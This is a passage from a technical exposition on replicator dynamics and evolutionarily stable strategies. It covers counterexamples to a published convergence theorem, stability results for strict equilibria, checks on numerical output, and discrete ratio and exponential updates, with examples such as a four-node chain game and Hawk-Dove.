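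When node 3 chooses B, node 2 has one neighbour on each label, with equal weights, so it is indifferent and can mix in any proportion. B is a best response for node 3 as long as $p \le 1.5 - p$, that is, $p \le 3/4$. So the profiles with $q = 0$ and $p$ between 0 and 3/4 form a continuum of equilibria, with (B, B) at one end. The rest of the edge $q = 0$, where $p$ is above 3/4, consists of fixed points that are not equilibria. The only other equilibrium is (A, A), because if $q$ is positive, node 2 strictly prefers A, so $p = 1$, and then node 3 strictly prefers A as well.

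On any trajectory that starts in the interior, $p$ and $q$ stay strictly between 0 and 1, so $\dot p$ is positive and $p$ increases. This means $p$ cannot converge to 0, its value at (B, B). (B, B) is therefore a Nash equilibrium that no interior trajectory converges to, and the "if" half of the published theorem is false.

The other equilibria in this game are all interior limits. Along any interior trajectory the quantity

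$$\frac{p^3(1-p)}{(1-q)^4}$$

stays constant, which one can check by differentiating its logarithm: the terms are $6q(1-p)$, $-2pq$ and $4q(2p-1.5)$, and they add up to zero. The constant determines where a trajectory ends. A run that starts at $p = 0.3$ and $q = 0.1$ has the value 0.0288. It ends on the edge $q = 0$ at the point where $p^3(1-p)$ has the same value, which is $p \approx 0.355$. By starting at a suitable point with smaller $p$, a run can reach any equilibrium on the continuum except the one at $p = 0$.

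On the continuum $p^3(1-p)$ is at most $27/256 \approx 0.105$, reached at $p = 3/4$. At the uniform start the constant equals 1, so a run of the continuous equation from there cannot end on the continuum and must converge to (A, A). At first $q$ falls, because node 3 earns 0.5 from A and 1 from B. It reaches a minimum of about 0.43 when $p$ passes 3/4, and after that both probabilities rise towards 1.

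### Which equilibria are out of reach

In the chain game, label B is weakly dominated for node 2. B earns $1-q$ and A earns $1+q$, so B is never better and is worse whenever node 3 might choose A. In general, if strategy $h$ weakly dominates strategy $k$, the ratio of $h$'s probability to $k$'s never falls along an interior trajectory, because the payoff difference determines its growth rate. The probability of $k$ therefore cannot approach 1, so no interior trajectory converges to an equilibrium in which a player is certain to play a weakly dominated strategy.

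For example, Weibull's market-entry game, used earlier to show that weakly dominated strategies can survive, has an equilibrium in which the firm stays out and the incumbent is certain to fight. No interior trajectory converges to it. The game has the same structure as the chain, with node 2's label A corresponding to yielding and node 3's label A to entering. It appears in the same chapter as Weibull's theorem about limits, so the book that both papers cite for the "if and only if" claim also contains a counterexample to that claim.

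An equilibrium can fail to be the limit of any interior trajectory even when none of its strategies is weakly dominated. *Higher Order Game Dynamics* mentions a two-player game in which player 1 earns 1 for matching player 2, and player 2 always earns 0. In one equilibrium, player 1 plays the first strategy for certain and player 2 mixes evenly. Neither of player 1's strategies dominates the other. Player 2's probabilities never change, because all of player 2's payoffs are equal, so a trajectory can end at this equilibrium only if player 2 starts at the even mixture. But then player 1's two strategies earn the same, so player 1's probabilities do not change either, and an interior trajectory stays where it began and never reaches the equilibrium.

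All these examples rely on ties, because an equilibrium can be unreachable from the interior only if some unused strategy earns exactly as much as the ones in use. If every unused strategy earns strictly less, the probabilities of the unused strategies shrink exponentially near the equilibrium. The stable manifold theorem, a standard result about differential equations near a fixed point, then gives a surface of starting points from which the trajectories converge to the equilibrium, and this surface extends into the interior. For example, if the link between nodes 1 and 2 had weight 0.9 instead of 1, (B, B) would be a strict equilibrium and would attract all nearby trajectories. With weight 1.1, (B, B) would not be an equilibrium.

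How often ties occur depends on the data. Erdem and Pelillo compute the weights for images and newsgroup articles from distances, so exact ties between sums of these weights are improbable. Their citation and web-page data sets start from a matrix that records only whether each link is present. A node there can easily have as many neighbours with one label as with another, so the false half of the theorem is more likely to fail.

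An equilibrium in the interior always counts as an interior limit, for a trivial reason that Weibull notes: a trajectory that starts there stays there. In matching pennies under the standard equation this is the only trajectory that converges to the equilibrium, since all the others circle it. The mixed equilibrium of the coordination game does a little better. Apart from itself, it attracts exactly the starting points with $p \ne q$ that satisfy

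$$p(1-p)^2 = q(1-q)^2 ,$$

for example $p = 0.2$ and $q \approx 0.488$. From any point off this curve, the run goes to one of the two pure equilibria. So even where an equilibrium is an interior limit, it may take an exactly chosen starting point to get there. The evolutionary approach uses a single starting point and so finds at most one equilibrium.

### Checking an output

The theorem about interior limits describes what happens as time goes to infinity. A computer stops after finitely many steps and stores probabilities with limited precision, so a run that starts in the interior can return a profile that isn't close to an equilibrium.

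In the chain game, the point $p = 0.99$, $q = 10^{-6}$ is very close to the fixed point (A, B). Node 3 earns 0.99 from A and 0.51 from B there, so its probability of playing A grows at a rate of 0.48. But that probability starts at $10^{-6}$, so it is still below 0.02 after 20 time units and takes almost 29 to reach one half. At the start the probabilities change by less than $10^{-6}$ per time unit. A program that stops when changes fall below $10^{-5}$ would therefore halt at once and report the labels A and B, although node 3 could nearly double its payoff by switching to A.

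If a strategy does badly early in a run, its probability may become so small that the program rounds it to zero or deletes the strategy to save time. The rest of the run then stays on a face, where the proof no longer applies.

A program can avoid this error by computing the regret of the final profile over all the players who are free to choose. This requires the payoff of every pure strategy, including those with zero or negligible probability. In the example the regret is about 0.48, so the profile is not an equilibrium even though the changes between steps are small. The update already computes the payoffs of all strategies in use, so the test adds little work unless the program has been skipping strategies.

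If an unused strategy is better, the user can give it some probability and continue the run. In the chain game, mixing 1 per cent of the uniform mixture into (A, B) gives $p = 0.995$ and $q = 0.005$, and the equation then leads to (A, A). Bournez and Cohen build a similar correction into their randomised process, which sometimes takes a small step towards a strategy drawn uniformly at random so that no strategy is permanently lost.

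A profile can still be an equilibrium when an unused strategy earns exactly the average payoff, but the tie is worth noting. If a program returns (B, B) in the chain game, the profile passes the test, even though node 2's unused label A earns the same as B. No interior run converges to that profile, so node 2 must have started with label A at zero or too near zero for the difference to show, or the program must have rounded A's share to zero.

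## Stability and the evolutionarily stable strategy

Rounding errors disturb every numerical run, so a run normally ends at an equilibrium only if small disturbances die out near it. Biologists defined the evolutionarily stable strategy with a similar requirement in mind. Many mixed equilibria meet this requirement in a single population, but none do when each player has a separate population.

### The definition for one population

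John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) in 1973. Maynard Smith developed the idea in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (1974) to explain why animals often settle conflicts by ritual and display. The setting is one large population whose members meet in random pairs and play a symmetric game, in which both players choose from the same strategies and have the same payoff table. The payoff of strategy $y$ against strategy $x$ is written $u(y, x)$.

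Suppose that almost everyone plays $x$ and a small fraction $\varepsilon$ plays a mutant strategy $y$. The average advantage of an $x$-player over a mutant is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\big[u(x,x) - u(y,x)\big] + \varepsilon\,\big[u(x,y) - u(y,y)\big].$$

Strategy $x$ is an ESS if, for every mutant $y \ne x$, this advantage is positive whenever $\varepsilon$ is small enough. Payoffs against $x$ then decide the outcome unless they are equal, so for each mutant one of two conditions must hold:

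- $u(x,x) > u(y,x)$, or
- $u(x,x) = u(y,x)$ and $u(x,y) > u(y,y)$.

Either way, no strategy earns more against $x$ than $x$ does, so both players using an ESS is always a Nash equilibrium. If $x$ is a mixed ESS, a mutant $y$ that plays only one of the pure strategies in the support of $x$ earns the same against $x$ as $x$ does. A mixed ESS must therefore also satisfy the tie-breaking condition $u(x,y) > u(y,y)$, which means that $x$ earns more against the mutant than the mutant earns against itself.

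The standard example is Hawk-Dove, in which two animals compete for a resource worth 2. A hawk fights until it wins or is injured, and a dove retreats from a hawk. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 4 from injury, for an average payoff of $-1$. Two doves share the resource.

| Strategy | Payoff against hawk | Payoff against dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

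Hawk and dove both earn 1/2 against an even mixture, so every mutant does as well against it as the even mixture itself. A mutant that plays hawk with probability $p$ earns $1 - 2p^2$ against itself, while the even mixture earns $\tfrac32 - 2p$ against the mutant. The even mixture therefore earns $2(p - \tfrac12)^2$ more, which is positive whenever $p \neq \tfrac12$, so it is an ESS. Some games have no ESS, such as rock-paper-scissors with a payoff of 1 for a win and $-1$ for a loss. The only candidate there is the even mixture, but it earns 0 against rock and rock also earns 0 against itself, so the tie-breaking condition fails.

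### How the definition relates to the replicator equation

The definition of an ESS compares payoffs at one moment and does not describe how a population changes over time. Under the one-population replicator equation, every ESS is asymptotically stable and every asymptotically stable state is a Nash equilibrium, but neither converse holds.

Weibull proves that an ESS is asymptotically stable with a measure of distance from information theory, the relative entropy. For a population in state $y$ it is

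$$H(y) = \sum_h x_h \ln\frac{x_h}{y_h},$$

where the sum covers the support of $x$. It is zero when $y = x$ and positive otherwise. Each share $y_h$ grows at rate $u(h,y) - u(y,y)$, so

$$\dot H = -\sum_h x_h\big(u(h,y) - u(y,y)\big) = -\big(u(x,y) - u(y,y)\big).$$

Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund proved in 1979 that an ESS $x$ earns more against every other nearby strategy $y$ than $y$ earns against itself. Near an ESS, $H$ therefore falls as the population converges to $x$. In Hawk-Dove it falls at a rate of $2(p-\tfrac12)^2$. If the ESS is in the interior, the population converges to it from every interior starting point.

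The other implication follows from the theorem on interior limits, because interior trajectories that start near an asymptotically stable state converge to it.

The coordination game shows that a Nash equilibrium need not be stable. With a single population, the mixed equilibrium has a share of 1/3 playing A. A population that starts above this share moves to all A, and one that starts below it moves to all B.

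For a state that is asymptotically stable but not an ESS, *Evolutionary games on graphs* gives a family of three-strategy games taken from a book by Cressman. One member of the family has these payoffs:

| Strategy | Against the first | Against the second | Against the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | −3 | 4 |
| Second | 6 | 0 | −4 |
| Third | −2 | 3 | 0 |

Nearby populations spiral into the equilibrium $(18, 20, 21)/59$, but it is not an ESS. A mutant that plays the second strategy whenever the incumbent would play the third does as well as the incumbent against the incumbent. Against this mutant, another mutant earns about 0.64 and the incumbent about 0.51. The population still returns to the equilibrium because growth of the second strategy makes the third profitable again, and this cycle repeats as the population spirals inward.

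An asymptotically stable state must attract nearby trajectories, and trajectories that start close to it must also stay close. Weibull describes a three-strategy game in which every interior trajectory converges to the state where everyone plays the first strategy, although that state is unstable. If a few players adopt the third strategy, it can spread until almost everyone uses it. The second strategy then replaces the third, and the first finally replaces the second. A run of the replicator equation would converge to the state, but a small disturbance could move it far away again before it returned.

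### Several populations leave only strict equilibria

With one population per player, a mutant in population $i$ never meets another mutant from population $i$. If the other populations have not changed, a mutant that earns the same as the incumbents is at no disadvantage, however common it becomes, so the tie-breaking condition cannot favor the incumbents.

Weibull makes this precise with a weak definition. A profile $x$ is evolutionarily stable if, whenever a small enough fraction of each population switches to its part of some other profile $y$, the incumbents in at least one population earn more than the mutants there. Take a $y$ that differs from $x$ only in player $i$'s strategy. In every other population the "mutants" play the incumbent strategy and earn the same, so the incumbents in population $i$ must be the ones who earn more. Their opponents have not changed, which gives $u_i(x)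 > u_i(y_i, x_{-i})$. This holds for every player and every deviation, so $x$ is a strict equilibrium. Conversely, if every deviation at $x$ loses payoff, it still loses payoff after a small enough change in the other populations. **With several populations, the evolutionarily stable profiles are exactly the strict equilibria, and they are always pure.**

Selten was the first to reach this conclusion, in the working paper *A note on evolutionarily stable strategies in asymmetric animal conflicts* (Selten, 1978), published as an article in 1980. He studied a slightly different setting, with one population in which the two animals in a conflict have different roles, such as owner and intruder, and can condition their behaviour on the role. For two-player games this is formally the same as having two populations. Taylor's 1979 definition, which sums the incumbents' advantages over all populations,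 also selects the strict equilibria.

The standard replicator equation selects the same profiles, since a profile is asymptotically stable if and only if it is a strict equilibrium. *The Stabilisation of Equilibria in Evolutionary Game Dynamics through Mutation* (Bauer, Broom and Alonso, 2019) states that strict equilibria, evolutionarily stable profiles and asymptotically stable points are equivalent. Authors sometimes credit the result on asymptotic stability to Ritzberger and Weibull, but their *Evolutionary Selection in Normal Form Games* (1993) calls it already known that "virtually only" strict equilibria are asymptotically stable. Weibull's book credits Hofbauer and Sigmund (1988) and Ritzberger and Vogelsberger (1990).

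A strict equilibrium attracts nearby trajectories because each player's alternatives earn less than that player's equilibrium strategy, both at the equilibrium and at all points near it. By the log-ratio form of the replicator equation, the probability of each alternative relative to the equilibrium strategy then shrinks exponentially, so trajectories that start close enough to the equilibrium stay close and converge to it.

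A pure profile that is not strict cannot attract all nearby states. If some player has a better strategy, that strategy grows from any positive share. If a player has only an equally good alternative, every mixture of the two is a fixed point while the others keep their strategies, so there are other fixed points arbitrarily close to the profile. The equilibrium (B, B) in the chain of four nodes is an example. It remains to show that no mixed profile attracts all nearby states.

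### The volume argument

No interior profile is asymptotically stable under the replicator equation. If one were, a small cloud of starting points around it would shrink to a single point and the cloud's volume would go to zero, which cannot happen under this equation.

Consider two players with two strategies each. Player 1 plays the first strategy with probability $p$, which follows $\dot p = p(1-p)F(q)$, where $F(q)$ is that strategy's payoff advantage over the second and depends only on player 2's probability $q$. The dynamics stretch a small cloud of states in the direction of $p$ at the rate $\partial \dot p/\partial p = (1-2p)F(q)$. The relative growth rates of $p$ and $1-p$ are $(1-p)F(q)$ and $-pF(q)$, which also add up to $(1-2p)F(q)$. The cloud therefore stretches in the direction of $p$ at the same relative rate as the product $p(1-p)$ grows, and the same is true for $q$.

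This holds in general. Let $P$ be the product of all the probabilities of all the players. For any number of players and strategies, the volume $V$ of a small cloud satisfies

$$\frac{\dot V}{V} = \sum_i\sum_h \big(u_i(h, x_{-i}) - u_i(x)\big) = \frac{\dot P}{P},$$

so the ratio $V/P$ stays constant along every trajectory. Near an interior profile $P$ is close to a fixed positive number. $V$ therefore cannot go to zero there, and no interior profile can be asymptotically stable. Near a pure profile $P$ itself goes to zero, so a cloud can shrink into a strict equilibrium without contradiction.

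Weibull's version of the proof divides the speed of the whole system by $P$. Each point then follows the same path at a different speed, and the volume itself stays constant. The technique goes back to Amann and Hofbauer (1985).

A profile in which some players mix and some strategies are unused lies in the interior of a face. This face is invariant under the dynamics and is the space of profiles of a smaller game. The same argument therefore shows that the profile does not attract nearby profiles, even within the face.

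The argument holds only if each player's payoffs don't depend on that player's own probabilities, and this condition fails in a single population. In one-population Hawk-Dove, if the share of hawks is $p$, hawks earn $2 - 3p$ and doves earn $1 - p$, so $\dot p = p(1-p)(1-2p)$. Differentiating the last factor adds the term $-2p(1-p)$ to the stretching rate, and this term contracts the cloud.

The volume argument is also about the standard equation, and its conclusion fails for the adjusted equation, which divides by average payoff. Under that equation, play in matching pennies spirals into the mixed equilibrium. Ritzberger and Weibull (1995), in the journal version of their paper, extend the argument to dynamics in which a player's speed of adjustment depends on the player's average payoff but never falls as that payoff rises. The adjusted equation is outside this class because it slows players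 with high payoffs. *Higher Order Game Dynamics* shows that only pure profiles can attract an open set of starting points in versions of the equation where payoff differences drive the acceleration of the probabilities.

### Hawk-Dove with one population and with two

In a single population that follows $\dot p = p(1-p)(1-2p)$, every interior starting mix converges to half hawks. A population that starts with 10 per cent hawks reaches 49 per cent after about 8.4 time units.

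With two populations, let $p$ and $q$ be the shares of hawks in each. Hawks in one population do well when the other population has few hawks:

$$\dot p = p(1-p)(1-2q), \qquad \dot q = q(1-q)(1-2p).$$

The profile $p = q = 1/2$ is still an equilibrium, but it is now a saddle, so trajectories approach it from some directions and leave it in others. Near it, the sum of the two deviations from 1/2 shrinks like $e^{-t/2}$, while their difference grows like $e^{t/2}$. One population ends up all hawks and the other all doves. This is a strict equilibrium, since a lone deviator in either population would lose 1 in payoff.

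The population that starts with the larger share of hawks ends up all hawks. Suppose the shares start at $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.21$. At first both rise, as they would in a single population. The quantity $p(1-p)/[q(1-q)]$ stays constant along the path, so $p$ peaks at about 0.41 when $q$ passes 1/2. After that $p$ falls to 0 and $q$ rises to 1.

If the two shares are exactly equal at the start, they stay equal and converge to 1/2. The uniform start of the evolutionary approach is already this mixed equilibrium, so a run from there returns the even mixture with zero regret, although almost every other starting point leads to one player playing hawk and the other dove.

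A small difference breaks the symmetry, but slowly. From $p = 0.501$ and $q = 0.499$, the hawkish population reaches 99 per cent hawks after about 15.6 time units. With a difference of $10^{-16}$, about the size of a rounding error in ordinary computer arithmetic, it takes about 77 time units. A program that stops when the probabilities change very little would stop long before then. If it computes both players' updates with identical operations, rounding may never separate them at all. In games with interchangeable players, a small random perturbation of the uniform start therefore makes the program more likely to reach a strict equilibrium.

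Weibull finds that the mixed equilibrium is also a saddle point under the adjusted equation, so dividing by average payoff does not stabilize it, although it does stabilize the one in matching pennies.

### Where mixed equilibria do appear

A strict equilibrium attracts a neighbourhood of starting points, so the method finds these pure equilibria robustly. A run can still end at a mixed equilibrium if it starts on an exceptional path, as with equal starting shares in Hawk-Dove, or if the game has ties.

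*Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (2014) shows that in symmetric polymatrix games, called network coordination games there, the replicator equation converges to a weakly stable equilibrium from all starting points except a set of volume zero. In a weakly stable equilibrium, if one of two mixing players switches to a single pure strategy from their support, the other remains indifferent among the strategies in theirs. The mixed equilibrium of the coordination game is not weakly stable, because a player whose partner switches to A strictly prefers A.

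An equilibrium in which only one player mixes passes the test automatically, because there is no second mixing player to disturb. The equilibria on the continuum in the four-node chain are all of this kind, and each attracts only some of the nearby points.

A set of equilibria can be asymptotically stable even when none of its members is. *Congestion, equilibrium and learning* (2007) proves this for the minority game, in which an odd number of players choose between two options and the less crowded option pays more. With three players, suppose a player wins 1 for being alone on a side and 0 otherwise. If player 1 chooses A and player 2 chooses B, player 3 cannot be alone on either side, so is indifferent between them. The six pure equilibria, together with the equilibria in which only the indifferent player mixes, form a closed loop. The loop attracts nearby trajectories, and their starting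 points determine where on the loop they end. Equilibria with more than one mixing player are unstable.

Some games have a stable face but no stable equilibrium. Suppose that each player of matching pennies also has a third option that always pays $-2$, less than any other outcome. Both players abandon it, and play then circles the mixed equilibrium of ordinary matching pennies. Ritzberger and Weibull prove that a face is asymptotically stable exactly when, at every profile in the face, each strategy outside it earns less than the player's current average. They also prove that every such face contains a set of Nash equilibria that survives small changes in the payoffs. The dynamics may still not converge to any of these equilibria, even though it narrows down the strategies.

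Changing the equation is another option. Bauer and colleagues add mutation, which constantly pulls each population towards a fixed mixture $m_i$ of its strategies:

$$\dot x_{ih} = x_{ih}\big(u_i(h,x_{-i}) - u_i(x)\big) + M\,(m_{ih} - x_{ih}).$$

In matching pennies with an even mixture for $m_i$, any positive mutation rate $M$ turns the closed curves into spirals that approach the equilibrium at rate $M$. The saddle in Hawk-Dove remains a saddle if $M < \tfrac12$, since the difference between the populations grows at rate $\tfrac12 - M$. In general the resting point with mutation is only near an equilibrium, so the user accepts some regret in return for convergence.

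### Algorithms that do test for an ESS

Despite its name, the "approach of evolutionarily stable strategies" does not test whether the profile it returns is evolutionarily stable. Its update compares each pure strategy's payoff with the player's current average payoff, and does not evaluate mutants that mix strategies or meet copies of themselves. In matching pennies, the method returns the even mixture when started from uniform strategies, although the game has no evolutionarily stable profile. The method may well return a strict equilibrium, which is evolutionarily stable in the multi-population sense.

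The original ESS definition does not apply to most games in which people use replicator dynamics, because it requires interchangeable players who all use the same strategy. For such symmetric games, Palm extended the definition to more than two players in 1984, and Broom, Cannings and Vickers developed it further in 1997. The extended definition compares the payoffs of the incumbent and mutant strategies against opponents who all play the incumbent strategy. If the payoffs are equal, it compares them again with one mutant among the opponents, then two, and so on. The incumbent strategy must earn more in the first comparison where the payoffs differ.

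Ganzfried (2025), in *Computing Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Multiplayer Games*, gives the first algorithm for finding such strategies in games with three or more players. The algorithm enumerates the possible supports, of which there are $2^c - 1$ for $c$ strategies. On each support it looks for an equilibrium in which everyone plays the same strategy, and then for others with the same support. It then tests whether a mutant could invade each equilibrium. Strict equilibria pass immediately. For the rest, it tries every pure mutant that ties with the incumbent, then solves an optimisation problem to search for the most successful mixed mutant.

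One of Ganzfried's examples with three players and two strategies has two mixed equilibria, which play the first strategy with probability 1/3 and 1/2. Only the equilibrium at 1/2 is an ESS. A single population would move towards it from any starting share of the first strategy above 1/3. If each player had a separate population, this equilibrium would not attract nearby states, because it is mixed.

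Ganzfried ran the algorithm on 100 random three-player games for each number of strategies from three to eight. A full search took 0.05 seconds on average with three strategies and 15 seconds with eight. In the games with eight strategies it found 1,482 symmetric equilibria, of which only 258 were evolutionarily stable. Testing against pure mutants ruled out most of the others. Of all 600 games, 20 had no ESS. So an arbitrary symmetric equilibrium is a poor guess at an ESS, at least in random games. The number of supports doubles with each extra strategy. *Computing Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) points out that this rules out direct enumeration in many games played over several moves, where the number of pure strategies is exponential in the size of the game tree.

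### How hard it is to find an ESS

Conitzer (2018) proved in *The Exact Computational Complexity of Evolutionarily Stable Strategies* that deciding whether a symmetric two-player game has an ESS is complete for $\Sigma_2^P$, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Problems in this class involve deciding whether some choice works against every possible reply. Here the choice is a strategy, and the replies are the mutants it must repel. Even checking whether a given strategy is an ESS is coNP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it in every game unless P = NP.

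Conitzer first proves that it is hard to decide whether a game has an ESS that uses only certain permitted strategies. To remove the restriction, he adds an exact duplicate of each forbidden strategy. No ESS can use a strategy that has a duplicate, because a mutant could shift probability to the duplicate and earn the same payoff as the incumbent in every encounter. He finds it ironic that a concept meant to model how simple processes reach equilibrium is harder to compute than Nash equilibrium. He acknowledges that games in practice may have structure that makes the problem easier.

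Checking whether a strategy is an ESS becomes even harder with more players. Blanc and Hansen (2022), in *Computational Complexity of Multi-Player Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, show that with five players it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has no real solution. They also report a four-player example by Milchtaich in which a strategy repels every mutant whose population share is small enough, but no single positive threshold works for all mutants. Such a strategy need not beat every nearby strategy, so the relative-entropy proof of asymptotic stability does not cover it.

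These hardness results do not apply to the evolutionarily stable profiles of a game with one population per player. Those profiles are strict equilibria, and a program can find them all by checking, for each pure profile in the payoff table, whether any player can deviate without losing payoff. This takes time polynomial in the size of the table, but for polymatrix games with many players the table is too large to search.

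Testing whether one output is a strict equilibrium takes little computation. The user rounds the final profile to a pure one, recomputes the payoffs, and subtracts each player's best alternative payoff from the payoff of the chosen strategy. If all these margins are positive, the profile is strict and therefore evolutionarily stable. In Hawk-Dove, the profile with one hawk and one dove has a margin of 1 for both players. The even mixture reached from the uniform start is not strict, because both strategies earn 1/2.

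## The update in discrete steps

The replicator equation describes continuous change, but a program has to update the profile in discrete steps. The simplest step follows the equation for one unit of time with each probability's rate of change held fixed, so that $x_{ih}$ becomes $x_{ih} + x_{ih}(u_i(h,x_{-i}) - u_i(x))$. Mukhopadhyay and Chakraborty (2021), in *Periodic Orbit can be Evolutionarily Stable*, study this map for a single population and note that for some payoffs the result falls outside the range from 0 to 1. For example, if two strategies each have probability 1/2 and one earns 6 more than the other, the better one's new value is 2. The ratio update and the exponential update avoid this by multiplying each probability by a factor and then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1.

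### Deriving the two updates

The ratio update comes from counting generations. Suppose that all members of population $i$ reproduce at the same moment and then die, and that each player of strategy $h$ leaves $u_i(h, x_{-i})$ offspring. The number playing $h$ grows from $N_{ih}$ to $N_{ih}\,u_i(h,x_{-i})$, and the whole population grows from $N_i$ to $N_i\,u_i(x)$. Dividing the first number by the second gives the new share:

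$$x_{ih}(t+1) = x_{ih}(t)\,\frac{u_i(h, x_{-i}(t))}{u_i(x(t))}.$$

*Improved Dynamics for the Maximum Common Subgraph Problem* (2024) derives the one-population version in this way, for a program that looks for the largest structure two networks share. The derivation needs non-negative payoffs because the number of offspring cannot be negative.

The exponential update starts from the log-ratio form of the replicator equation. If payoffs stay constant for a time $\eta$, the logarithm of the odds between strategies $h$ and $k$ changes by exactly $\eta$ times their payoff difference. The exponential update treats payoffs as constant for that long, then recomputes them:

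$$x_{ih}(t+1) = \frac{x_{ih}(t)\,e^{\eta u_i(h, x_{-i}(t))}}{\sum_k x_{ik}(t)\,e^{\eta u_i(k, x_{-i}(t))}}.$$

The user chooses the step size $\eta$. Computer scientists know this rule as multiplicative weights or Hedge and use it in learning problems where a player sees only the payoffs of the available strategies. *Multiplicative weights in monotropic games* (2014) replaces the exponentials with their linear approximation, $1 + \eta u$, and calls the result the discrete replicator dynamic.

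Both updates fit into the same short program:

```
set x[i][h] = 1/c for every player i and strategy h
repeat at most K times:
    u[i][h]    = payoff to player i from h against the current x
    average[i] = sum over h of x[i][h] * u[i][h]
    if no u[i][h] exceeds average[i] by more than the tolerance: stop
    ratio update:        x[i][h] = x[i][h] * u[i][h]
    exponential update:  x[i][h] = x[i][h] * exp(eta * u[i][h])
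    divide each player's probabilities by their sum
return x
```

The program computes all payoffs before it changes any probability, so the players update their strategies simultaneously. In the ratio update, the sum in the rescaling line is the average payoff.

The ratio update multiplies the odds between two strategies by the ratio of their payoffs, and the exponential update multiplies them by the exponential of $\eta$ times the payoff difference. From an even mixture, a strategy that earns 2 while the other earns 1 moves to probability 0.667 under the ratio update and 0.731 under the exponential update with $\eta = 1$. If the payoffs are 102 and 101, the exponential update still gives 0.731, but the ratio update gives only 0.502. Multiplying all payoffs by 10 leaves the ratio update unchanged but makes the exponential update's change in log-odds ten times as large.

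### The same rule in computer vision

The ratio update has a second origin in computer vision, and Erdem and Pelillo's classification game descends from it. In *Scene Labeling by Relaxation Operations*, Rosenfeld, Hummel and Zucker (1976) wanted a program to interpret each part of a picture by using its relation to the others. One of their examples is a line drawing of a triangle. Each line can be a convex edge, a concave edge, or the edge of a surface, on one side of the line or the other, that hides what lies behind it. These four options give 64 combinations for the triangle, but only eight are geometrically possible: a floating triangle, a triangular hole, and a flap folded up or down along any of the three sides.

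Their first method deletes every label that has no compatible partner on some other line, and repeats until nothing changes. It cannot use uncertain evidence, such as a faint highlight that makes a convex edge more likely, so they gave the labels weights. In one version the weights could only fall. In another the weights were probabilities updated by a linear rule, but in many cases they converged to the same limit whatever their initial values, so the evidence in the picture did not affect the result. This led them to nonlinear rules.

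Let $p_i(\lambda)$ be the weight of label $\lambda$ for object $i$, and let $r_{ij}(\lambda,\mu) \ge 0$ measure how compatible that label is with label $\mu$ for object $j$. The nonlinear rule, in its form for non-negative compatibilities, is

$$p_i(\lambda) \leftarrow \frac{p_i(\lambda)\,q_i(\lambda)}{\sum_\mu p_i(\mu)\,q_i(\mu)}, \qquad q_i(\lambda) = \sum_j\sum_\mu r_{ij}(\lambda,\mu)\,p_j(\mu).$$

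This is the ratio update for a polymatrix game. Objects are players, labels are pure strategies, and a label's payoff is the support $q_i(\lambda)$ it receives from the other objects.

Hummel and Zucker defined a consistent labelling in 1983 as one where no object could increase its weighted support by changing its own weights. Their conditions for consistency are the same as the support test for a Nash equilibrium, but no one made the connection until 1991, when Miller and Zucker pointed out that finding a consistent labelling is the same problem as finding an equilibrium of a polymatrix game. The 1976 rule was a heuristic until Pelillo proved in 1997 that, with symmetric compatibilities, every step increases the total support until the process reaches a fixed point. Even without symmetry, a labelling that corresponds to a strict equilibrium attracts all nearby starting points.

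Torsello and Pelillo instead developed a continuous-time version of relaxation labelling. They argue that continuous systems are easier to build in parallel analogue circuits, easier to analyse with calculus, and more plausible as models of biological computation. Only the easier analysis matters when computing an equilibrium on an ordinary computer, and it helps only if the discrete program behaves like the continuous equation.

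### The chain game, step by step

In the chain of four nodes, node 2 earns $1+q$ from label A and $1-q$ from B, and node 3 earns $p$ from A and $1.5-p$ from B, where $p$ and $q$ are their probabilities of choosing A. At the uniform start node 2 earns 3/2 from A and 1 on average, so the ratio update raises $p$ from 1/2 to 3/4. Node 3 earns 1/2 from A and 3/4 on average, so $q$ falls to 1/3. The exponential update with $\eta = 1$ takes a similar path:

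| Step | Node 2, ratio | Node 3, ratio | Node 2, exponential | Node 3, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 1/3 | 0.731 | 0.378 |
| 2 | 6/7 | 1/3 | 0.853 | 0.369 |
| 3 | 12/13 | 2/5 | 0.924 | 0.418 |
| 4 | 28/29 | 16/31 | 0.965 | 0.504 |

Node 3's probability of A, $q$, first falls because its neighbour node 4 is labelled B, then rises as node 2's probability of A approaches 1. Under the ratio update, $q$ does not change in the second step, because with $p = 3/4$ both of node 3's labels earn 3/4. Freezing players whose probabilities have stopped changing, in order to save time, would therefore fix $q$ at 1/3 permanently. In later steps, A earns node 3 almost 1 and B about 1/2, so the odds in favour of A roughly double at each step, and $q$ passes 0.99 at the eleventh.

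In this game, both updates end where the continuous equation does, with both nodes playing A, but they take different paths. The ratio update takes $q$ down to 1/3, while the continuous path never goes below about 0.43.

### Negative payoffs and added constants

The ratio update needs non-negative payoffs and a positive average. If the average is positive and one strategy's payoff is negative, that strategy's probability becomes negative. If two strategies earn $-2$ and $-1$, the average from an even mixture is $-1.5$, and the update multiplies the probability of the worse strategy by 4/3. In the textbook version of matching pennies, where the loser gets $-1$, the average at the uniform start is zero and the update is undefined. If a strategy's payoff is exactly zero, the update sets its probability to zero permanently.

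Zero averages can also occur in real data. In one group of Erdem and Pelillo's experiments, a document gets payoff from another only if the first cites or links to the second, so a document with no outgoing links gets zero payoff from every class. Erdem and Pelillo report that the method failed on all of these link data sets, and they suspect sparsity was the cause. The failures stopped when they gave every pair of documents a small positive weight. Division by zero would explain both the failures and why the added weights prevented them, although Erdem and Pelillo do not say how the runs failed.

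The usual remedy for negative payoffs is to add a constant $C$ to all of them. This has no effect on the equilibria or on the continuous equation, but it does affect the ratio update, which becomes

$$x_{ih}\,\frac{u_i(h,x_{-i}) + C}{u_i(x) + C} = x_{ih} + \frac{1}{u_i(x)+C}\;x_{ih}\big(u_i(h,x_{-i}) - u_i(x)\big).$$

The ratio update is a step of length $1/(u_i(x) + C)$ along the replicator equation, so a larger $C$ makes the step shorter. In the biological derivation, adding 1 to every payoff means that each parent survives alongside its offspring. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, start from a model of this kind, in which the number of individuals playing $h$ is multiplied by $1 + \delta u_h$ over a time $\delta$. Their update is the ratio update with $C = 1/\delta$.

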